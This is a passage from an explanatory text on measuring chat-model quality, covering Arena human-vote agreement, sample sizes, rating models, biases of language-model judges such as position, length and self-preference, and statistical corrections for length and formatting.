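Chiang and colleagues tested how often Arena users agree with experts. They sampled battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Two graduate students, serving as the experts, judged the answers again without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The users agreed with the experts in 73% to 83% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%.

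Raw agreement can be misleading when one model is much stronger, because two judges who both usually pick that model will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The kappa values in the table are estimates based on how often each judge chose GPT-4-Turbo, with every vote treated as a win for one side.

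| Judges | GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users and expert 1 | Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.07 |
| Users and expert 2 | Llama-2-13B | 77.8% | 73.0% | 0.18 |
| The two experts | Llama-2-13B | 89.8% | 79.1% | 0.51 |
| Users and expert 1 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 67.1% | 0.20 |
| Users and expert 2 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.1% | 70.7% | 0.42 |
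| The two experts | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79.4% | 75.6% | 0.16 |

These figures are rough, and allowing for ties would probably raise them. But they suggest that much of the agreement came from GPT-4-Turbo's strength, and they support the quality of the votes less strongly than the raw percentages do. When two models are evenly matched, chance agreement is only about 50%, so 75% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.5.

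The experts also preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the users did. Its win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo was 76.3% with users, and 82.5% and 89.4% with the two experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute the users' lower agreement with experts mostly to users making mistakes and overlooking factual errors.

### Asking about correctness separately

A single vote can't show how a judge weighed a pleasant answer against a correct one. The developer should therefore ask users which answer they prefer, and separately have experts check each answer for errors. If the same people do both, they should state their preference first, since looking for errors could change it.

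Suppose users prefer the refined model on 120 of 200 prompts, a win rate of 60%. Fact-checkers find errors in 42 of its answers and in 30 of the baseline's. For 16 prompts, both answers contain an error. That leaves 26 prompts where only the refined model made one and 14 where only the baseline did. Only these 40 prompts can show a difference in accuracy, and a standard test gives

z = (26 − 14) / √40 ≈ 1.90

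This is just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. So the 200 prompts that show a clear gain in preference are not enough to establish whether errors became more common. A developer who reports "no significant loss of accuracy" on this evidence would be claiming too much.

### How many votes a comparison needs

For n independent votes and a win rate of p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. One of the smaller gains in the refinement experiment was a win rate of 52.7%. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so if each produced one win or loss, the standard error would be about 1.76 points and the interval would be roughly 49% to 56%, which includes both a slight loss and a useful gain.

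But that win rate was length-controlled, so the simple formula is only a guide. Weighted or adjusted scores need a bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws 805 prompts at random from the original 805, allowing repeats, and recalculates the whole score, including the adjustment. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

It is better to decide on the number of votes in advance. Power is the chance that a test will detect a gain of a given size. To tell a true win rate of p from 50% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

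n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

| True win rate | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | About 200 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 52.7% | About 2,700 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes roughly four times as many votes. Careless judges also increase the number of votes needed. If one vote in five is a coin toss, a true win rate of 60% appears as 58%, and the developer needs about 300 votes instead of 200.

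### Votes that are not independent

Ten votes from one person carry less information than one vote from each of ten people, because a person who likes lists will tend to vote for them every time. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of votes per person, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 votes carry as much information as 1,000 / 1.9, or about 530, independent votes. If 500 people cast two votes each instead, the 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 910 independent ones. Recruiting more people is therefore usually better than asking the same people for more votes.

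The same problem arises when several people judge the same pair of answers. Their votes show what people think of those two answers but add little information about how the models handle other prompts.

Kirk and colleagues accounted for repeated votes from the same person by clustering standard errors by participant. An evaluator using a bootstrap can make a similar correction by resampling participants, with all their votes, instead of individual votes.

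### Multiple comparisons and the best checkpoint

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of 20 cases where no difference exists. The refinement experiment made 24 comparisons. If rewriting had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 24 tests would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 24, or about 0.002.

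That is often stricter than necessary. Kirk and colleagues instead limited the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those a study reports as significant. The correction changed one conclusion. The personalised model's lead over the pooled model in first choices had a p-value of 0.045 before the correction and 0.054 after it, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and often release the one with the highest score. Selecting a checkpoint this way also biases the comparison in the new model's favour. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and the developer tests each on 200 prompts. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average about 55.4%, even though nothing has improved. Checkpoints from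 one run resemble each other, so the real bias would be smaller.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and measure the gain on another. The second set must stay unused until the developer has made every choice, including the training data and the temperature.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Jung and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. In a standard battle, a visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing model A, model B, a tie or "both are bad".

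Arena compares some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues describe a rule that favours pairs whose win rates would become more precise with another vote. In a simulation, this rule needed 4,400 votes to reach a precision that took 6,800 with random pairing. The rating calculation gives less weight to each vote on a frequent pair so that these pairs don't dominate the ratings.

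Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model by finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable under the formula for the chance that A beats B. That formula doesn't cover ties, so Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. This has the same effect as counting a tie as half a win. Arena says it chose Bradley–Terry partly because the model is easy to extend, for example to adjust for style.

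The published ratings use the Elo scale mentioned earlier, so a lead of d points predicts a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Solving for d gives

d = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

For a win rate of 60%, p / (1 − p) is 1.5 and the rating difference d is about 70 points. A win rate of 55% corresponds to about 35 points, and 52.7% to about 19. A model that beats its twin 60% of the time won't necessarily gain 70 points on Arena, because it faces other opponents there.

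A small lead on Arena can be real and still matter little to a user. In sample ratings that LMArena published with *Arena-Rank*, its open-source rating code, OpenAI's o3 scored 1,079 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,061. Their 95% intervals did not overlap, but with an 18-point lead, o3 would be expected to beat Gemini only 52.6% of the time. In the same ratings, o3 led a version of GPT-4o by just over one point, so each would be expected to win about half the time.

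Chiang and colleagues account for this uncertainty when they rank models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place. They widen the intervals to allow for the many models in the ranking, which is another correction for multiple comparisons.

Under its April 2026 policy, Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more (Arena, 2026). With 1,000 independent votes against evenly matched opponents, the win rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or roughly 22 rating points. Developers may test several unreleased variants on Arena before choosing one to publish.

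Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, is an alternative to Bradley–Terry. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) describes a study in which researchers fitted several rating systems to some of the votes and tested them on the rest. Glicko tended to give the most consistent results, particularly when some models had far more comparisons than others.

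### Differences between users

An overall rating averages over people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. It compared each user's ranking with the overall one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

With Bradley–Terry ratings, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, which change after each vote, the average was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail to predict the preferences of most users.

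The number of votes per user is too small to support such a strong conclusion. The users had written 59 prompts on average, and the data covered 20 models. If each prompt led to one vote, a typical user saw each model about six times, and a win rate from six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Bradley–Terry is especially unreliable with so few votes, because a model that wins all its battles gets an infinite strength estimate unless the software limits it. Even users who shared the crowd's tastes could therefore get very different rankings. Simulating such users with the same number of votes would show how much of the divergence is noise.

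Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' ratings from their topics and writing style. Their predictions had 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley–Terry than predicting the average for everyone. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users, the same ones they had used to choose its design, so the improvement is probably overstated.

Other evidence suggests that users' tastes do differ. In a preliminary analysis of Arena votes, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that the differences were mostly about style, including readability, length, tone and formatting. Preferences also varied by task, with people tending to favour complex language in answers about mathematics and code but not in practical advice.

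A 60% win rate could mean that everyone slightly prefers the new model, or that 60% of people always choose it and 40% never do. A developer can look for such differences between users by reporting win rates separately for each main group of users and type of task. Each group then needs enough votes of its own.

### When a few votes decide the top rank

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Testing every combination of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings exactly.

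| Data | Votes removed | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, answers with web search | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, expert votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, the top two models were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal ratings. In both of the removed votes, the second-ranked version had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect on the ratings. If Bradley–Terry gives a model a 95% chance of winning and it loses, the vote pulls its rating down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent.

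These are worst cases, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, and that a large number of votes does not by itself make first place secure. MT-Bench was more stable, perhaps because of its expert judges and carefully written questions, but it also had only six models.

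When comparing two models, a developer can run the same check by counting. If the new model leads by 120 votes to 80, reversing the result means removing 41 of its wins, or about a fifth of all the votes. If it leads by 101 to 99, removing three wins is enough.

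## Language models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many of the gains described so far were measured using language models as judges. According to the documentation of AlpacaEval, the test used to calculate the refinement experiment's win rates, 1,000 human judgments cost $300 and took about ten hours, while GPT-4 produced the same number for less than $14 in under half an hour. At that price, a developer can test every version of a model, but the results are useful only if the judge prefers the same responses as the intended users.

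### One AlpacaEval comparison

The model under test answers each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and so does a baseline model, which is GPT-4-Turbo by default in version 2.0. When An and colleagues tested a Llama model trained only on responses, their baseline was its counterpart trained on pairs. One of the prompts asks for common topics in job interviews for computer scientists. A comparison on this prompt has five steps:

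1. Both models answer. The baseline writes a numbered list, and the response-only model names similar topics in a sentence.
2. The software puts the answers in random order and labels them "m" and "M", so the judge sees no model names.
3. The judge, a version of GPT-4, reads the prompt, both answers and an instruction to pick the best output. It must reply with one label and nothing else.
4. The software reads the probability that the judge assigns to each label. Suppose the list gets 0.72, the sentence 0.18 and all other tokens 0.10. Ignoring the other tokens, the response-only model scores 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.72), or 0.20.
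5. The software averages the scores from all 805 prompts, which gives the win rate.

These probabilities are invented, but GPT-4 did prefer the list. The first version of AlpacaEval counted only wins and losses. For three prompts with scores of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.55, it would have given a win rate of 67%, while version 2.0 gives the average score, 55%.

The instruction, reprinted in *ReIFE* (2024), is to choose the best output "from a human perspective". The judge has no correct answer to compare with and must reply in one word, so it cannot work through a calculation first. It can therefore easily fail to penalize a mistake in a fluent answer.

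Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the ranking of 20 models also changed with the choice of baseline. One reason is that a judge's choices can contradict each other, as in the preference cycles mentioned earlier. This happened on 4% to 8% of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, depending on the models compared, and on more than 20% when GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Comparing every model with every other reduced the problem.

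### MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

In MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, the judge usually grades one model's answers without seeing a competitor's. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reprints the instruction for the second turn, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria. Depth and level of detail may favour longer answers.

Like AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard compares two answers, but its prompts come from real conversations on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, compared the three tests on 20 leading models of the time in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024).

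| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's task | Grade one conversation | Choose between two answers | Choose between two answers |
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Pairs of models it could tell apart | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $25 |

The second row is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. MT-Bench ranked the models about as well as AlpacaEval, but its scores were rarely precise enough to distinguish two models.

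### Agreement on rankings and on single answers

A judge can agree with people on how models rank, on which of two answers is better, or on both. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured agreement on ranking. Across 38 models, the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's was 0.94, and it rose to 0.98 after they corrected for length. An and colleagues cite the 0.98 in support of their judge.

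Agreement on single answers was much lower. In AlpacaEval's own tests, an earlier GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human raters 69.2% of the time. One human rater matched the majority of the others 65.7% of the time, so much of the disagreement was among the raters.

A ranking can be right even when many single judgments are wrong, because random errors average out. If a judge makes random mistakes in 30% of comparisons, a true win rate of p appears as

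0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)

Win rates of 60%, 70% and 80% then appear as 54%, 58% and 62%. The differences shrink, but the order stays the same.

Errors that always favour the same model do not average out. In AlpacaEval's tests, a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the human majority in 62.2% of comparisons, seven percentage points below GPT-4. But the rule's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking. This correlation is imprecise because the ranking covered only nine models.

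Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show that which pairs a judge gets wrong matters more than how many. They simulated judges that all agreed with people in 60% of comparisons. Judges that erred mostly on pairs of similar quality ranked the items well, while those that erred on pairs of very different quality did not. Language models showed a similar pattern when judging school texts. When Brocai and Becker swapped the order of the texts, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, but their rankings correlated about equally with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69).

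A correlation of 0.98 across 38 models is reassuring for someone ranking many different models. It is little help to a developer deciding whether a 55% win rate between a refined model and its twin reflects a real difference, because the two models' answers will often be similar in quality, and judges are least reliable on such pairs.

How well a judge performs also depends on the kind of test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 judges with expert preferences on MT-Bench and with known correct answers on JudgeBench. Llama-3.3-70B, which Cayir and colleagues used as both rewriter and judge, had the fifth-highest kappa for agreement with the experts but the second-lowest for agreement with the correct answers.

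Even the best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of only 0.51, despite 85% raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three labels (A, B and tie) were equally common, correcting for chance would lower 85% only to a kappa of about 0.77. Difficulty with ties may explain much of the remaining gap, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called ties and the kappa probably includes them.

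### Position bias

To test for position bias, an evaluator shows the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. The results vary widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%, and found a gap of 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba.

The same judge can also behave differently on different material. When the two answers swapped places, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of pairs from MT-Bench and 38.0% from JudgeBench. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 78.7% for the same model on a set of long answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a small position bias on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when comparing summaries, the model strongly favoured the second one.

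Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts each time (test–retest reliability 0.992) because it kept favouring the same position.

Some verdicts change when two similar answers swap positions only because the judge is undecided between them. If a judge picks one answer with probability q whatever its position, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that four open judges changed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs after a swap, so position must have affected the judges' choices.

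Judging every pair in both orders corrects position bias better than AlpacaEval's random order, which evens it out only on average. To combine the two verdicts, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) counts a win only if they agree and a tie otherwise, while Xu and colleagues average the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 0.90 probability of being better when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, the average is 0.65, which preserves a preference that the first method would record as a tie.

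The tie rule also makes real gains look smaller, just as frequent ties do in human votes. If 55.4% of pairs are ties, a model that wins 60% of the rest has a win rate of only 54.5%.

### Preference for long answers

The simplest test is to ask the same model for longer or shorter answers. Dubois and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's baseline model. Its win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. That rate fell to 22.9% when they asked the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

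More recent judges may be less sensitive to length. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and none of their 21 judges had a correlation above 0.011. They used only one set of judging instructions and warn that others could give different results. The correlations are surprisingly low, since a judge that agrees with people should share some of their preference for longer answers. The experts who judged MT-Bench answers may not have had that preference. Either way, a developer should test the judge on answers from the models being compared.

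An evaluator can give the judge a rubric, or list of specific criteria, that gives no credit for repetition or padding. The evaluator can also report a length-controlled win rate.

### Preference for its own or related text

A judge that favours its own answers may be biased, or its answers may really be better. Awuni and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges rated the same answers. They used four families of open models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and no judge rated text it had written itself. Their measure for each family is

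lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges

where support is the average share of the vote that a judge gives the family's answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the others | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

With answer quality held constant, the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased toward their own families. A simpler comparison would have been misleading, because the Qwen judge favored Qwen's answers far more than those of other families, while the Yi judge gave Yi no such advantage. That difference arose because all the judges favored Qwen's answers and disfavored Yi's. The bias was 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma, and averaged 6.7 across the four families.

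Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. The judges assigned each token of related text about twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for this difference, the estimated effect shrank by 61%.

Studies that ignore the judge's ability can overstate self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem may choose a wrong answer by mistake, no matter which model wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced judges' own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

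In a medical test, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding model names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, even when the labels were false.

A panel of judges from different developers gives no single model family the deciding vote. But in Awuni and colleagues' data, changing the mix of judges altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

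Rubrics appear to help less with self-preference, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites evidence that the bias persists even when the criteria are objective. Reference answers are more promising where a correct answer exists. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), a judge given the expected answer to a probability question agreed with people on 99 of 100 responses.

### Style, facts and a shortcut audit

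AlpacaEval's developers noticed early on that their model judges, like the paid human raters, gave more weight to style than to factual accuracy. In 2024, the SOS-Bench researchers likewise concluded that model judges put style ahead of factuality and safety. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that model judges had given high scores to outputs with no relevant content.

The JudgeBench results show that newer judges are better at recognising correct answers, but a judge can still get a high score by using shortcuts. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in EmoPrefer, a test about emotions in video. People watch a clip and choose the more accurate of two descriptions by different models, and a judge must predict their choice.

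Yang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model using only the length of each video description and which model had written it. They compared it with two judges of about seven billion parameters, one given the descriptions and the other also given the video and sound. Scores combine precision and recall, and random guessing gives about 50.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs where the usual loser won |
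|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Length and author | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Judge with text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Judge with text, video and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The judge given every source of information scored only one point higher than the model given nothing to read or watch. Authorship mattered much more than length, so restricting the test to descriptions of similar length barely changed the result.

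The judges were not told which of seven models had written each description, but the writing style revealed it. A basic word-counting program identified the model with 99.5% accuracy. The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, and always choosing the model with the higher win rate matched the human choice in 66% of pairs.

The last column of the table shows that the judges relied on a similar shortcut. When people preferred the description by the usual loser, trained judges still chose the usual winner 63% to 80% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni, which was not trained on these votes, did so 64% of the time.

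Yang and colleagues then trained a version of the judge whose score could not depend on a description's length or on the win record of the model that wrote it. Its performance fell to 50.5, about the level of guessing. The audit shows that a judge can do well on EmoPrefer without checking either description against the video. It does not prove that the human votes were only about style, because some models may win often by describing emotions better, and removing the win record would remove that real difference too.

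The same shortcut can affect comparisons between a refined model and its twin, because every pair contains the same two recognisable styles. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing wins between authors, matching lengths, collecting several human votes per pair and reporting results separately for pairs where the usual loser won. A developer can also repeat the researchers' basic check by predicting the judge's verdicts from length and formatting alone. If those predictions are nearly as accurate as predictions made from the content, the win rate is weak evidence of better content.

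### When related models rewrite and judge

Judging becomes circular when the judge also rewrote the training data, as in Cayir and colleagues' experiment, or is related to the model that did. Such a judge may prefer the new model because its text is familiar, and the developer may mistake the higher win rate for evidence that the rewriting improved the answers.

Awuni and colleagues' results suggest roughly how large the effect could be. If two models are equally good and one has fully adopted the style of the judge's family, a lift of 6.7 points would raise its win rate from 50% to about 57%. They tested finished models, not models trained on text from the judge's family, so the real effect could be smaller or larger. The Llama judge gave Cayir and colleagues' smaller model a win rate that exceeded the other judges' average by a similar margin.

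Some evidence suggests that the problem is limited. AlpacaEval's developers found that fine-tuning on a judge's outputs did not seem to affect win rates much, and that judges from three companies ranked a sample of models in the same order. The AlpacaEval leaderboard still carries a warning that judges may favour models fine-tuned on their outputs. A bias of several points could also leave the ranking of very different models unchanged, yet account for the whole gain in a comparison between nearly identical models.

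The effect can grow if the same judge also selects the training responses, the rewriting prompt and the final checkpoint, because each choice favors whatever that judge overrates. Using a different developer's model for the final test avoids reusing the same judge, but models from different companies may share training data and preferences, so it cannot replace human judgments.

### Checking a judge-based gain

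Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks before relying on a judge: reporting kappa as well as raw agreement, swapping the order of answers, repeating the judgments at least three times, and testing the judge on both preferences and correct answers. To measure a gain from rewritten responses, evaluators should also use judges from developers that had no part in the rewriting or selection, and report each judge's win rate separately.

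The most important check is to have people vote blind on a random sample of the same pairs. Their votes show whether the judge favours one of the two models, and they can be used to correct its win rate:

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all other pairs + (people's win rate − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose a language model judge gives the refined model a 62% win rate on 2,000 pairs. On a separate sample of 200 pairs, the judge prefers the refined model 61% of the time and people prefer it 54% of the time. Subtracting this 7-point gap gives a corrected win rate of 55%. If the judge and the people agree on 70% of the sample, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 63%. This includes 50%, so the gain could be chance. The 200 human votes alone would give an interval of about 47% to 61%, so adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts does not make the estimate more precise.

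If the judge agreed with people 90% of the time and the win rates stayed the same, the corrected interval would narrow to about 50–60%. Even a judge that ranks models well therefore saves human votes only if it also agrees with people on individual answers.

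## Correcting scores for length and formatting

A judge may pick the longer of two answers because it gives better advice or simply because it has more text. Evaluators often correct for this statistically. They estimate how strongly length and formatting influence the votes, then calculate what the win rate would be if the two models' answers did not differ in these features.

### The shared idea

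The correction adds one term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w·d)))

As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Here, d is the difference between their answers in a surface feature such as length, and w is the weight of that difference in the votes. An evaluator uses logistic regression to find the values of a − b and w that best fit the votes, then sets d to zero to get the adjusted win rate.

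In an invented example, a refined model beats its baseline on 120 of 200 prompts, or 60%. Its answer is longer than the baseline's on 150 prompts and shorter on the other 50. The difference in length is about the same size each time, so d can be 1 when the refined model's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter.

| Refined model's answer | Prompts | Wins | Win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
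| Longer | 150 | 96 | 64% | 0.575 |
| Shorter | 50 | 24 | 48% | −0.080 |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. In the formula, they equal (a − b) + w when the refined answer is longer and (a − b) − w when it is shorter. So a − b is the average of the two log-odds, 0.248, and w is half the difference between them, 0.328. When d is zero, the win rate is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.248)), or about 56%.

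The correction makes the result less precise because the adjusted win rate depends heavily on the 50 prompts with shorter answers. The 95% interval is about 53% to 67% for the raw win rate and about 48% to 64% for the adjusted one. Unlike the raw interval, the adjusted interval includes 50%, so the gain could be due to chance.

The method also needs the length difference to vary across prompts. If the refined model's answers were longer by the same amount on all 200 prompts, the votes would determine only the sum (a − b) + w, not a − b and w separately.

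### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues published AlpacaEval's length correction in 2024. They model the probability that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b as

P(m preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model term + length term + prompt term)))

- **Model term: θₘ − θ_b.** This is the difference in strength between the two models, as in Bradley–Terry.
- **Length term: φ · tanh(Δ / s).** Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The tanh function flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and two as 0.96. The weight φ has its own value for each model.
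- **Prompt term: (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ.** γₓ reflects how difficult prompt x is for the baseline, and ψ sets how much that difficulty affects each model's chances. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The length-controlled win rate is the average of the formula over the 805 prompts, with the length term left out. As with an ordinary win rate, a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 30% into 70%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, lose these properties.

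Dubois and colleagues estimated the prompt difficulties once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and then fitted the other values for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore does not change the older scores.

The correction made it much harder to change a model's score by telling it how long its answers should be. With length control, GPT-4-Turbo scored 41.9% when asked for concise answers and 51.6% when asked for detailed ones, a gap of about 10 points instead of 41. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something the user needed.

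Models with short answers gained most from the correction. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places in the ranking of March 2024. Snorkel's Mistral model, which combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the increase has a p-value of 0.07, so there is some doubt that the match improved.

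The win rates in An and colleagues' refinement experiment are already corrected for length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the large gains on Dolly and LIMA. But the correction does not adjust for headings, lists or a friendly tone, and the rewriting prompt asked for clear structure and friendliness.

### Arena's style control

In August 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and why the Claude models ranked so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) responded with a correction for four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The formula is

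P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)))

where each z starts as a proportional difference between the two answers:

(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

Twenty extra tokens add little to a long answer but can double a short one. The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalised these values to make the weights comparable.

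| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest weight. When LMSYS left it out, the weight for lists more than tripled. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so when the regression omits length, the weight for lists includes part of the effect of length.

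The correction changed several ranks considerably.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length and formatting lowered the ranks of two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, which had shared sixth place with much larger ones. LMSYS also describes a substantial rise for Llama-3.1-405B, but with both controls its overall rank stayed at 6, while its rank on difficult prompts moved from 4 to 3.

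### Adding tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended style control to emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive.

The unit of the features is not reported. If it is one standard deviation, the usual choice, each weight can be converted to a win rate. Between two otherwise equal models, the one whose answer is longer by one unit would win about 56% of the time (1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381))). The last column gives this win rate for every feature.

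| Feature | Weight | Win rate from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headers | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |

On the Elo scale, the length effect would be worth about 41 points. That is more than the 26 points that separated first place from tenth in Arena's text ranking in late November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site. The effect of length may have changed since 2025, however.

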